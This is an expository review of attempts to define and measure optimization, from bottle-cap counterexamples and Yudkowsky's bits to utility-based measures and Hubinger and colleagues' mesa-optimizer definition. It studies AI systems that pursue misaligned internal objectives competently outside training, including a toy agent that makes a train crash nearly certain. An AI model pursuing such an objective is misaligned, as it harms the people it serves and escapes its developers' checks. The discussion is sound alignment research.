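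Filan agreed that this was important but replied that, under the proposal, the earth's crust is downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no Holiday Inns without it. Natural selection is too, and the liver is downstream from an optimizer of its owner's income. A further requirement, added later in the discussion, was that the optimizer must have helped to cause the system. This excludes the crust, which formed long before anyone built a hotel, and most livers, though perhaps not one transplanted so that the patient could go back to work.

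The larger difficulty is that the repaired test answers a different question from Filan's. Every trained controller has been optimized for reward by its training process, and Filan wants to know whether the controller itself also optimizes.

Another suggestion is to consider the steps between a system and its distant effects. The liver affects the bank balance only through its owner's health, so it is better described as a health optimizer. But it affects health only by changing the blood, and always choosing the nearest effect would mean describing everything as a maximizer of its own exact physical effects. The commenter therefore wanted to penalize complicated descriptions, perhaps measuring complexity against the concepts an observer already has. A layperson would then call the liver a health optimizer, because explaining its specific functions takes a lot of new information. A medical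 scientist, who can describe those functions simply, would list them instead.

The same discussion contrasts the liver with the brain. Knowing about the bank account helps to summarize what a brain does, while knowing about health gives a better summary of what a liver does. This seems right, because someone who wants money may change jobs, move savings to another bank or sue an employer, and these actions have little in common except their effect on the balance. The contrast also keeps the proposal from excluding people, who also earn money only through intermediate steps. But the penalty makes the verdict depend on what the observer knows, which Filan was trying to avoid. The proposal also doesn't rule out the bottle cap, which acts on the water directly. Filan saw some hope in the idea of a natural subgoal, because "subgoal" is a computational notion and might lead to a definition based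 on what a system computes.

The commenter who required an optimizer to sense something, have a choice of actions and connect the two applied this to the liver as well as the cap. A liver senses the state of the blood but not the bank balance, and the blood is a very poor proxy for the balance. The proposal does not specify how good a proxy has to be, and many things people would call optimizers sense only proxies. A thermostat, for example, measures the air around its sensor rather than the temperature of the whole house. A trained controller also meets the conditions easily, because it takes in observations and returns actions, and training has adjusted the connection between them so that reward tends to rise. Even a controller that just looked up a stored response to each observation would qualify.

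Another comment compares an ordinary bottle cap with a superintelligent one that has manufacturing arms and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. In a quiet cupboard both caps stay on, so the counterfactual-difference test gives them the same result. If someone tries to remove them with pliers, the ordinary cap comes off and the superintelligent one probably doesn't. The commenter concluded that a genuine optimizer succeeds in a much larger set of environments, including hostile ones.

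This proposal resembles Oesterheld's thought experiment of placing an odd organism in different environments, and it handles the liver well. If the owner's bank is about to fail, an accountant trying to protect the balance will move the money, while the liver will keep working as before. The liver raises the balance only when keeping its owner alive happens to be enough.

Someone replied by asking how the commenter was counting circumstances and how much weight each one should have. If nobody touches the bottle in 95 of 100 circumstances and someone attacks it with pliers in the other five, the ordinary cap succeeds 95 times and the superintelligent one at most 100, which is hardly a difference in kind. With the proportions reversed, the ordinary cap succeeds only five times. The same person added that a boulder can outperform a human at some tasks in the circumstances that are actually likely.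 Staying on the same hillside for a century would be one such task. An optimizer can also be fragile. Flint's square-root program, unlike a bottle cap, fails if someone unplugs the computer. Flint's later definition also depends on how a system responds to disturbance, so it has to specify which disturbances count.

### Optimizers that fail the test

These repairs are all meant to exclude things that pass the counterfactual-difference test too easily. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan considers optimizers that fail the test. The original Frankfurt cases challenge the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In one, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to.

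In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player imagines what would happen after various moves and plays the ones that make a win more likely. Shin Jinseo, a Go master, is standing unnoticed behind the player. If the player vanishes or starts making terrible moves, Shin will take over and play even better.

Suppose the player has a 60 per cent chance of winning and Shin would have a 99 per cent chance. Removing the player then raises that side's chance of winning by 39 percentage points. Scrambling the player has the same effect, because the terrible moves bring in Shin. The player therefore fails the test for optimizing to win. The player also passes the test for optimizing to lose, because the player's presence raises the chance of losing from 1 per cent to 40 per cent.

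Less dramatic standbys are common in computing. If a company runs an AI agent and starts an identical copy whenever the agent crashes, deleting the agent barely changes the result. Under the test, the agent would not count as an optimizer, however hard it was searching for ways to reach its objective. One could also remove the standby before making the comparison, but would first have to decide which parts of the surroundings count as standbys. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer about the Go player, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent.

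One reader doubted that the Go case was a counterexample. If the player really wants that side to win, then the player is optimizing poorly by not letting Shin play. If the player isn't making a mistake, the goal is probably something else, such as winning unaided or having fun. This reasoning could give everyone the goal of doing exactly what they do, so the reader would allow only goals with simple descriptions. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, had already taken this approach.

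The reader also identified a weakness in it. The player doesn't know Shin is there. Suppose someone has spent their whole life in a room with one button. People outside have deceived them with every possible proof that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys beautiful paintings. The person likes paintings, so they press the button regularly. Anyone judging by results would conclude that the person wants to destroy paintings.

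Avoiding that conclusion would require averaging over all the worlds in which the person might be living. Given so much evidence that the button creates paintings, it does create them in most of those worlds. But the average requires a probability for each world. An observer who uses the same probabilities for everyone will think that people with different expectations are behaving foolishly. The alternative is to take the probabilities from the person's own mind, which requires finding out how that mind represents the world. The reader considers this the core problem. Saving the results-based test in this way would also require information about what is inside the system.

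### Looking inside the system

Filan's 2018 essay had already concluded that a better definition should involve the internal details of the algorithms that systems run. It did not supply such a definition, but it gave gradient ascent, the uphill version of gradient descent, as an example of an algorithm one might recognize this way. Filan calls it an optimization algorithm because each step improves the objective a little, which someone can see from the procedure without running it. Examining how things work also seems to give the right answers about the counterexamples. A bottle cap runs no algorithm, and nothing in a liver keeps track of money. The Go player compares moves the same way whether or not Shin is in the room.

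Looking inside a trained network is harder, because nobody wrote out the procedure it follows. Filan raised this difficulty with Hubinger on AXRP, arguing that training mostly selects for behaviour and that people could say very little about how networks worked internally. It might therefore be easier to predict that training will produce systems that *behave* as if they optimize an objective.

Hubinger agreed that machine learning focuses on behaviour, but considered this a problem. A model with an internal objective and a model with rules of thumb can behave identically in training and then very differently in a new situation. Which kind of model training produces depends on its inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger argued that since both models behave the same in training, those biases can only favour one model over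 the other because of its internal workings. This is a second reason to look inside models, besides avoiding dangerous test runs.

*Defining optimization* lists the bottle cap among its difficult cases. Adding a cap is a very small change that greatly reduces the number of places where the water could end up, yet neither the cap nor a capped bottle sitting still seems to be optimizing. In the later review that reported no definition meeting the challenge, Filan still endorsed the 2018 essay and the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. But Filan judged that the essay had not started a fruitful public conversation, and that any value it had lay in changing how other people thought about optimization.

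## Choosing the baseline and counting how much better the outcome is

The counterfactual-difference test and Yudkowsky's measure in bits both compare what happened with what would have happened without the optimizer, so both require a description of that other world. Altair found no satisfactory way to give one in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012). "Without the optimizer" could mean that its matter is gone, that the matter is there but does nothing, or that the optimizer never existed, and these can give different probabilities. Altair found the absence easier to imagine for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

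One of Altair's readers proposed using random output from the optimizer as the baseline. If an AI affects the world only through a network cable, the baseline is what would happen if every possible signal were equally likely. A paralysed person would not lose points for failing to raise an arm, since no signal from that person's brain could raise it. Altair replied that forest fires and car factories have no clear list of outputs, and that random outputs can do a lot of damage. A car with randomly moving controls jerks around and hits things, whereas a car with no abilities stays still. If random driving would leave the car undamaged one time in 64, a parked car would score 6 bits for staying undamaged, but it would score none if the baseline were a car with its engine off.

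### Forgetting the driver

Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) explains the difficulty with an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident that they will arrive. To score the friend in bits, one could rank the outcomes by how soon the car reaches the airport and use a driver who turns at random as the baseline.

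But the visitor doesn't expect the friend to drive randomly. The visitor is unsure about each turn but believes they will arrive on time whichever way the friend turns, because the friend knows the way. Suppose the visitor puts the chance of arriving on time at 99 per cent, and a random driver would arrive on time once in 1,000 trips. The friend then scores about 10 bits against the random driver, but only 0.01 bits against the visitor's actual beliefs. To get the 10 bits, the visitor has to forget that the friend is heading for the airport while still believing everything else about the car and the roads. Demski thinks people can often do this, but suspects that any written-out procedure would need an "agency detector" to pick out what to forget. If so, the measure could help check whether a suspected agent really is one, but it couldn't be used to find agents in the first place.

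A reader of the essay found this kind of deletion less strange. Someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds a grid of suburban houses doesn't have to forget anything, because their expectations didn't include any builders. Similarly, we can judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in their place. Demski agreed that people can do this but still doubted that anyone could describe it mathematically without first locating the agent.

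The typical person is also a very different baseline from random noise. The same program could score many bits against noise but none against an ordinary adult. People who use human intelligence as the baseline give little credit for solutions they find obvious, and in *Measuring Optimization Power* Yudkowsky gave this as one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress.

### A measure or a definition

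*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, reviews several ways of measuring optimization. A reader made the same complaint as Filan about Yudkowsky's measure, that a program should not stop being an optimizer for someone who knows how it works. The reply was that the bits quantify how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, which doesn't change when someone knows about the optimizer. The bits also measure how much optimization occurred without defining optimization, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. Optimization needs a separate definition, such as a system's state moving up an ordering. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) treats the same feature as a shortcoming, because ordinary Bayesian inference about a vaguely described process doesn't help identify the pace of AI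 development.

Another reply uses a robot that tidies a room. Its builder thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, so the robot scores log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits when it tidies the room. The more certain the builder is that the room would otherwise stay untidy, the higher the score, however well the builder understands the robot. Instead of imagining what would happen without the robot, an experimenter can set up the same messy room with and without it and record the results.

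This answers the complaint about knowledge well. It also means that Demski's point isn't an objection to the measure itself, since a measure doesn't have to identify the object it is applied to. But the experimenter still has to know that the robot is the thing to remove. The experiment would also assign bits of optimization to a bottle cap, since the cap makes a real difference to the water. And the experiment can't be done for evolution, because nobody can rerun history without it.

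One reader argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the score is meaningful only if the baseline reflects this. But assigning those probabilities requires already knowing what makes some results harder to reach than others, which is close to what the measure was supposed to reveal.

Counting outcomes without a baseline doesn't help. Another reader imagined a list of outcomes in which the laws of physics hold in one and break in a different way in each of a huge number of others. If the outcome with unbroken laws ranks first, anything that leaves physics alone would look like a superb optimizer. This reader concluded that every method relies on some baseline, including methods described as objective.

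Demski's own proposal uses Alice's honest beliefs as the baseline. Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if she would make the same choice as Bob, if she had that goal and learned what he chose. The friend driving to the airport meets this test, because anyone who wants to get there and learns that the friend would turn left should turn left too. Alice doesn't have to forget anyone, but she gets a yes-or-no answer instead of a number.

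Demski hoped to recover a partial ranking by asking whose choice Alice would follow after learning two people's choices. A reader found a case where the ranking fails. Bob and Carol both try to match a hidden coin. Bob is wrong 25% of the time and Carol 1% of the time, while Dave only signals whether Carol was wrong. Alice should always follow Carol over Bob, and Bob over Dave. But if she learns Carol's and Dave's choices, and Dave signals a mistake, she should choose the opposite of Carol.

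### More bits for a worse result

Measuring optimization in bits ignores how much better one outcome is than another, so it can rank the worse of two actions higher even when everyone agrees on the baseline. In a follow-up to their review, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give an example with three outcomes that are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so the action scores log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.585 bits.

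Another action is an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes, with an expected utility of only 2. The worst outcome scores 0 bits and the best scores log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so the gamble averages 0.792 bits, more than the action with higher expected utility.

Doing nothing has an expected utility of about 2.33 and scores 0.723 bits by the same calculation. Ranking the three options by bits therefore reverses their order by expected utility. The gamble comes first although it is worse than doing nothing, and the only action that is better than doing nothing comes last. This happens because averaging the bits treats 0, 0.585 and 1.585 as the utilities of the three outcomes. On that scale the best outcome is so far above the middle one that the gamble is worth taking.

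In the discussion of the 2023 review, Altair argues that optimization is only about a state moving up an ordering, and that utilities belong to agents, which have to choose between actions with uncertain results. An agent deciding between a 70 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 60 per cent chance of a better one needs to know how much better it is, whereas gradient descent just moves downhill. On this view, the mistake is averaging bits over a gamble, not using an ordering. The view is consistent, but it leaves no way to score an AI system acting in the world, because any such system's actions have uncertain results.

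Yudkowsky had already suggested a measure for this case. If someone knows the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan, they can calculate how improbable it is for a random plan to have an expected utility at least this high. If the three options above are the only plans and are equally likely, the sure middle outcome scores 1.585 bits and the gamble scores zero. This ranks them correctly, but it needs a baseline over plans, and the score is still the same whether the best plan is slightly better than the others or far better.

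MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel first tried weighting each outcome's probability by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. The best of the three outcomes then accounts for 4/7 of the weighted total and scores log₂ (7/4) = 0.81 bits, while the middle one gets zero, so the gamble still scores higher. The score also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million raises the best outcome's score to 1.58 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that such an addition can make the score arbitrarily low, but under their formula it brings the score back to Yudkowsky's.

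### Six requirements and what they leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then turned to the approach that Claude Shannon had used for information, which is to list the properties a good measure should have and find out which formulas have them. Their measure takes a baseline, the probabilities that result from an action, and a utility function. They asked for six formal properties:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities make only small changes to the score.
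2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. Adding the same number to every utility also leaves it alone.
4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. Choosing between two actions at random earns the corresponding average of their scores.

The second and third properties are there because the unit and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary. The fourth and fifth together make the score positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. The sixth holds exactly when the score of an action is an average of scores for individual outcomes, which is how Yudkowsky's bits work. The authors also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", but they did not define this formally.

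Yudkowsky's measure has only the second, third and sixth properties. The example with three outcomes shows that it lacks the first, fourth and fifth. It lacks the first because the best outcome scores 1.585 bits if the middle one is even slightly worse, but 0.585 bits if the two tie.

The theorem is that a measure has all six properties only if it is expected utility with a new unit and zero point:

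score = scale × (expected utility after acting − expected utility under the baseline)

The scale is a positive number that may depend on the baseline and the utility function. The proof starts from the sixth property, which gives every outcome a score and makes an action's score the average of its outcomes' scores. The outcome scores therefore behave like a utility function, and the fifth property ensures that they rank all gambles in the same order as the original utilities. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their unit and zero point. The fourth property fixes the zero point at the baseline, so only the scale is left undetermined.

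The example shows how tightly the utilities constrain the outcome scores. A gamble with a 1/4 chance of utility 0 and a 3/4 chance of utility 4 has an expected utility of 3, so it must score the same as getting 3 for certain. The middle outcome's score must then lie three quarters of the way from the worst outcome's score to the best one's, just as its utility does. Yudkowsky's scores of 0, 0.585 and 1.585 don't fit this pattern.

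One way to set the scale is to divide by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If these are the best and worst of the three, the sure middle outcome scores 0.167 and the gamble scores −0.083. Readers in 2012 and 2023 suggested dividing by a standard deviation under the baseline instead. Such scores are sensible but add little to expected utility itself. The authors admit that a cleverly chosen scale might produce something interesting, so they regard the theorem as moderately strong evidence against finding a measure this way, not as proof that none exists.

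A reader of the follow-up rejected the fifth property. Someone who wants as much income as possible could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job might pay more, but it isn't obvious that the robbery takes less optimization power. One reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. They disagree about whether a measure of optimization should reflect how hard a result is to achieve or how much the optimizer wants it. Yudkowsky's bits are closer to measuring difficulty, while the six requirements are closer to describing a measure of desirability.

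### Crediting only the change that was needed

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, suggested a measure that gives up the sixth property. It starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities away from the baseline, whether or not anyone likes the result. The action earns only the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high. Garrabrant's version measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If p is the baseline and q is another distribution, the divergence is:

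sum over all outcomes of p × log₂ (p / q)

Suppose a task succeeds half the time by default, and an action raises the chance of success to 3/4. With only two outcomes, the least disturbing way to do this well is to make success exactly 3/4 likely. The action therefore earns:

½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) = −0.292 + 0.5 = 0.208 bits

Raising the chance of success to 99 per cent scores 2.33 bits, and raising it to 99.9 per cent scores 3.98. If success becomes certain, the probability of failure in the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Any action that guarantees a unique best outcome that was not already certain gives an infinite score, even if the task succeeded 99 per cent of the time by default. The measure therefore can't distinguish a machine that always solves an easy puzzle from one that always solves a hard puzzle, because both score infinitely many bits.

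The infinity comes from the order in which the formula compares the distributions. If p and q are swapped, going from an even chance to certain success counts as exactly 1 bit, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure. Garrabrant's idea doesn't depend on one particular measure of disturbance, so the problem seems to be the chosen formula rather than the approach.

The example with three outcomes shows the effect of taking the least disturbance. Making the middle outcome certain is an enormous disturbance, because it rules out two outcomes that were each 1/3 likely. But probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes also give an expected utility of 3, and they are much closer to the baseline. The action therefore scores only 0.138 bits, the size of this smaller disturbance. When expected utility falls, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that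 would reverse the fall.

| Option | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's bits | Rescaled expected utility | Garrabrant's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.723 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.585 | 0.167 | 0.138 |
| Even gamble on worst and best | 2 | 0.792 | −0.083 | −0.020 |

Garrabrant's measure has the first five properties, but an action's score is no longer an average over outcomes. In the task with two outcomes, doing nothing scores zero and guaranteeing success scores infinity, but tossing a fair coin to decide between them gives a 3/4 chance of success and scores only 0.208 bits. So nobody can tell how many bits a finished object such as Yudkowsky's Corolla represents without knowing the probabilities that its designers' actions produced.

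### Growth rates and code lengths

In a 2012 essay, Altair had tried to use utility more directly. Altair wanted the measure to have the same sign as the change in expected utility, and wanted a constant amount of optimization power to make expected utility grow exponentially, since optimizers can use their gains to make further gains. The resulting formula divides the rate of change of expected utility by the absolute value of expected utility, so it depends on the zero point. An increase from 2 to 3 counts as 50 per cent, but adding 10 to every utility makes the same improvement an increase from 12 to 13, or about 8 per cent. Altair suggested that having no resources might be a natural zero, but later abandoned utilities for orderings.

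John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents, found a different connection between utility and bits in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). He turns any utility function on a finite set of outcomes into a set of probabilities by making each outcome's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, so outcomes with higher utility get shorter descriptions. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average description length. For example, someone building a house is making the world easier to describe in a code that gives short descriptions to worlds with houses.

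These bits don't measure optimization power, however. Each unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so multiplying all the utilities by ten also multiplies every difference in length by ten, although the preferences are the same. Wentworth points this out, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude from it that the equivalence is just expected utility with a constant added. Wentworth's own aim was to understand an optimizer as making the world resemble a particular model.

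### Axioms for a given amount of power

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, do without a formula for power altogether. They want to know what happens when a powerful agent optimizes for values slightly different from human ones, so they assume a power level k and set conditions on what it does. An optimizer, in their definition, is a rule that takes k, a target function and a baseline that rules nothing out, and returns new probabilities for the states of the world. It has to satisfy four axioms:

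1. With k at zero, the probabilities don't change.
2. The expected value of the target never falls as k rises.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any level below the target's upper limit approaches 1.
4. The expected value of the target approaches that upper limit.

The third and fourth axioms are equivalent if the target is bounded, as it is in all the paper's results. If the target is unbounded, the third axiom rules out an optimizer that leaves the world almost certainly worthless while putting a tiny probability on ever more valuable states. The fourth rules out one that makes good states almost certain while tiny probabilities of ever worse states lower the average.

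The standard example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's baseline probability by e^(k × target) and rescales the results to sum to one. If three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely at baseline, setting k to 1 changes their probabilities to about 1, 27 and 72 per cent. This is the smallest change to the baseline that achieves an expected value this high, if the change is measured by the KL divergence with p and q swapped.

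The axioms make it possible to prove results about every optimizer at once. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible states. People value three of these states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1. Any optimizer for the agent's values makes the crash nearly certain once k is large enough, whatever the baseline, because the crash is the agent's unique best state. More generally, if no state in a finite world is perfect by human standards and people don't value all states equally, a single mistaken value can be enough to cause this kind of catastrophe. Cross and colleagues prove only that such mistaken values exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

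The baseline problem doesn't arise here because the results concern unlimited power, but it returns at any finite power, where k means very little by itself. If the four railway states are equally likely at first, the Boltzmann optimizer crashes the trains about 31 per cent of the time when k is 1 and 70 per cent when k is 10. But the axioms also allow an optimizer that jumps straight to the best state as soon as k is above zero, so it always crashes them, even when k is 0.001. The paper recommends designs that limit optimization pressure, but we can't tell from k how much pressure is safe unless we also know which optimizer is being used.

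The definition also requires knowing what a system would do with every target and at every level of power. A trained controller has one set of parameters and no setting for k, and its developer doesn't know its target. The axioms describe what would follow if the controller were an optimizer for a particular target, but the developer can't use them to find out whether it is one.

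## Defining an optimizer by the search inside it

Developers who don't know a controller's objective can still, at least in principle, examine how it selects actions. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by this selection process, as a system that internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that score well on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system.

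Under this definition, an optimizer must itself search through a set of options and score them by an objective it contains. A search that somebody ran while designing the system doesn't count, and the system's outward behaviour doesn't matter. For example, two tic-tac-toe programs might always make the same moves, one by playing out every possible continuation and picking the best move, and the other by following a short list of rules for perfect play. Only the first is an optimizer.

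The paper calls the training process the *base optimizer*, because it searches for network parameters that do well on the developers' objective. If the trained network also meets the definition of an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (the paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to choose among its options is its *mesa-objective*. Training produces the mesa-objective by keeping whatever criterion led to good results, without anyone writing it down. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

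### The cap and its designer

The bottle cap runs no algorithm, so it isn't an optimizer under this definition, however many bits it would score on Yudkowsky's scale. Hubinger and colleagues, like Filan, instead call the cap's designer the optimizer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in a bottle. This conclusion doesn't require choosing a baseline or imagining the bottle without its cap.

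The paper calls the objective that a system appears to pursue its *behavioural objective*. It defines this more formally as the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Every object has a behavioural objective because, as with the brick, one can always invent an objective that rewards exactly what the object does. The bottle cap's behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which is not useful to know.

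A system can also have a sensible behavioural objective but no mesa-objective. On AXRP, Hubinger suggested as an example OpenAI Five, a group of agents that learned to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The agents looked as if they were trying to win. Hubinger guessed in 2021 that they contained many heuristics and little search, and that training had selected those heuristics because they won games.

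A mesa-optimizer works out new actions from its mesa-objective, so it may pursue that objective skilfully in situations its developers never tested, where heuristics that happened to do well in training may stop working. This is why Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search rather than by its behaviour in training.

### Three more cases

The paper counts training algorithms as optimizers because they search through parameter settings and improve them. Flint's square-root program therefore qualifies, although it holds only one guess at a time and never compares two. Its objective is a little less obvious because the program needs only the slope of (x² − 2)², which is 4x(x² − 2). A programmer could write just that formula, and the program would find the square root without ever calculating a score. The slope determines the objective apart from an added constant, so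 it seems fair to say that the program represents the objective, although someone would have to use calculus to recover it from the slope.

A tree-search planner is the clearest case. A chess program of this kind lists its legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth. It then assigns a value to each resulting position and works backwards to the best move. The options are lines of play, and the objective is the rule that values positions. The paper's example is TreeQN, a network whose designers built in a tree search over predicted future states. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network could learn something similar without anyone intending it.

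Image classifiers are generally not optimizers under the definition. Training searches for parameters that give few errors, while the finished network only turns an image into a label. A classifier with ten possible labels usually scores each one and outputs the label with the highest score, which could be called a search through ten options. Nearly every classifier would then be an optimizer, but its objective would be "the label that this network scores highest", which is hardly more informative than the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. To exclude this reading, the objective must be something more than the calculation that produces the answer. The only basis for this requirement in the definition is the word "explicitly".

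| System | Options it searches | Objective inside it | Optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | None | None | No |
| Gradient descent | Parameter settings | Training objective, or its slope | Yes |
| Tree-search planner | Lines of play | Rule for valuing positions | Yes |
| Image classifier | None, unless choosing a label counts | None, unless label scores count | Generally no |

### Why search should matter

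Hubinger and colleagues are interested in search because they worry about systems that push strongly towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume a system that searches will have a coherent objective. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

If a network can pursue a goal using heuristics alone, an inspection that looks for search could miss a network with a harmful goal. It could also flag a system whose search has nothing to do with any lasting goal. A crossword program, for example, searches its dictionary for words that fit the grid but has no aim beyond the current puzzle.

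The paper does give a reason to expect search in capable systems, using a simple model based on Yudkowsky's bits. Suppose training has P bits of optimization power to spend on a network that will face N different situations, each requiring its own way of acting. Training can tune the network's responses directly, but then has to spread its bits over all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building an internal search that contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation then receives:

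(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each bit of internal search uses up 1,000 bits of training. With 100 situations, adding one bit of search takes 10 bits of tuning away from each situation, so it's better to have no search. With 100,000 situations, adding one bit of search takes only 0.01 bits away from each, so search is clearly better. A very diverse environment, such as the real world, should therefore favour mesa-optimizers.

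The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One problem is that gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, and half of a search algorithm may be useless, so training might never reach the network that the formula favours. The time the network takes to run also matters, since a stored response is usually quicker than a search.

### What counts as explicit

On AXRP, Filan tested the idea of a represented objective with what Filan admitted was a bit of a troll question. A bad programmer writes a program to get through mazes quickly. A variable called "my_utility" contains the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" is supposed to maximize it but accidentally minimizes it. The two mistakes cancel out, so the program finds the shortest path.

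Going by the names, the program is very bad at optimizing for long paths. Hubinger answered that its mesa-objective is the negative of the stated utility, which favors short paths, and that anyone who could read the names but not the implementation would be badly misled. This seems right, because the code shows that the function minimizes.

Filan then pointed out that real optimizers are imperfect, so there may be no clean way to separate the objective from mistakes in pursuing it. The route planner that treats bridges as closed during odd-numbered hours has this problem. Its objective could be the quickest route, with a fault in the search, or the quickest route that avoids bridges in those hours, with no fault. Both descriptions fit the code. Hubinger replied that the definition is only for models with a relatively coherent objective and search process, and that many models have neither.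 That limits the problem, but an inspector would still have to decide which models are coherent enough.

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) interpreted "explicit" more strictly. In the comments, a reader asked whether an objective encoded in a neural network's connections would count as explicit. Barnett said no, because he considered something explicit only if one can easily extract it.

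This matters in practice because one proposal for making AI safe is to find a network's objective with interpretability tools and check it, which is much harder if the network has no clean objective to find. But defining an optimizer by how easily its objective can be extracted has the odd consequence that a network could become an optimizer when somebody invents a better tool for reading it, even if none of its parameters have changed. Filan made the same complaint about definitions that depend on what an observer can predict.

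A system may also represent a goal without searching for ways to reach it. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* mentions a thermostat, which acts on the difference between the actual and the desired temperature. Demski's *Selection vs Control* questions whether the definition should exclude such systems.

### When heuristics become search

A table of stored answers is never an optimizer under the definition, even if each answer is excellent. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of any model that learns the correct output for each input separately. Someone may have used an enormous search to fill in the table, but looking up an answer doesn't repeat that search, just as a chess player can take a move from a book of openings without redoing the analysis behind it.

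In Barnett's main example, a simple network learns to play a game called Chests and Keys, in which going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network could do this by following a wall until it sees a key and then walking towards the key. The only selection happens at the end of its computation, when it outputs the action with the highest score, though an observer might think it was comparing plans by how many keys they would collect.

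Under the definition, neither this network nor an image classifier is an optimizer. But the network could still go wrong in the way that worries Hubinger and colleagues. If the game changed so that keys no longer helped, the network might competently go on collecting them. Barnett concludes that the definition excludes good examples of the problem it is meant to describe.

Beren Millidge draws a related distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A *direct* optimizer works out a solution each time it is given a problem, as a tree search does. An *amortized* optimizer has learned from many solved problems to map a new problem directly to a likely solution. Most of the computation happens during training, so each new answer takes little. Barnett's network is amortized, and so is nearly everything that supervised learning produces. In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is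 a direct optimizer that has formed inside an amortized one.

Someone could test this distinction by looking at how each kind of optimizer responds to more computing power. With more time and computing power, a direct optimizer can keep searching and may find solutions unlike any it has produced before. More computing power makes an amortized optimizer better at modelling the solutions in its data, so Millidge expects its behaviour to stay closer to what it learned. But many of the best systems do both. AlphaGo, which plays Go, uses trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to explore them. Systems could combine the two methods in different proportions, and the definition doesn't specify how much search a system needs to count as an optimizer.

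It is also unclear what counts as search. John Wentworth wrote *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* after finding that people had radically different ideas of what the word meant. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, report that most people accept tree search as an example but disagree about evolution and gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues use gradient descent as one of their standard examples.

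People often search without listing candidates and scoring them. Someone planning a long trip knows early on that they will have to book a flight and get to the airport, whatever else they decide. A chess player may look for threats first, because every good plan has to deal with them. As NicholasKees and janus point out, this is a search over constraints. Someone who looked inside a network for complete candidate plans could miss this kind of search.

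In *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), Rubi Hudson tried to write a definition of search that would cover every case. It includes any process that starts with sets of possible actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends by choosing an action. Hudson thinks this definition includes everything one could reasonably call search and is therefore "useless" for finding search in a network. Most networks also produce an output in a fixed number of steps, so they can only approximate an open-ended search with a series of heuristics. Hudson suggests looking for smaller operations, such as evaluating an option or removing it from consideration.

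*Searching for Search* observes that a general-purpose search has to accept different targets, so the target should be separate from the machinery that looks for ways to reach it. This suggests a more promising test, which is to replace a network's target and see whether the same machinery finds good plans for the new one. Success would be strong evidence of both search and a represented objective. A lookup table would fail, because someone would have to rewrite all its answers. A search built for only one target might fail too, so the test is better at confirming search than at ruling it out.

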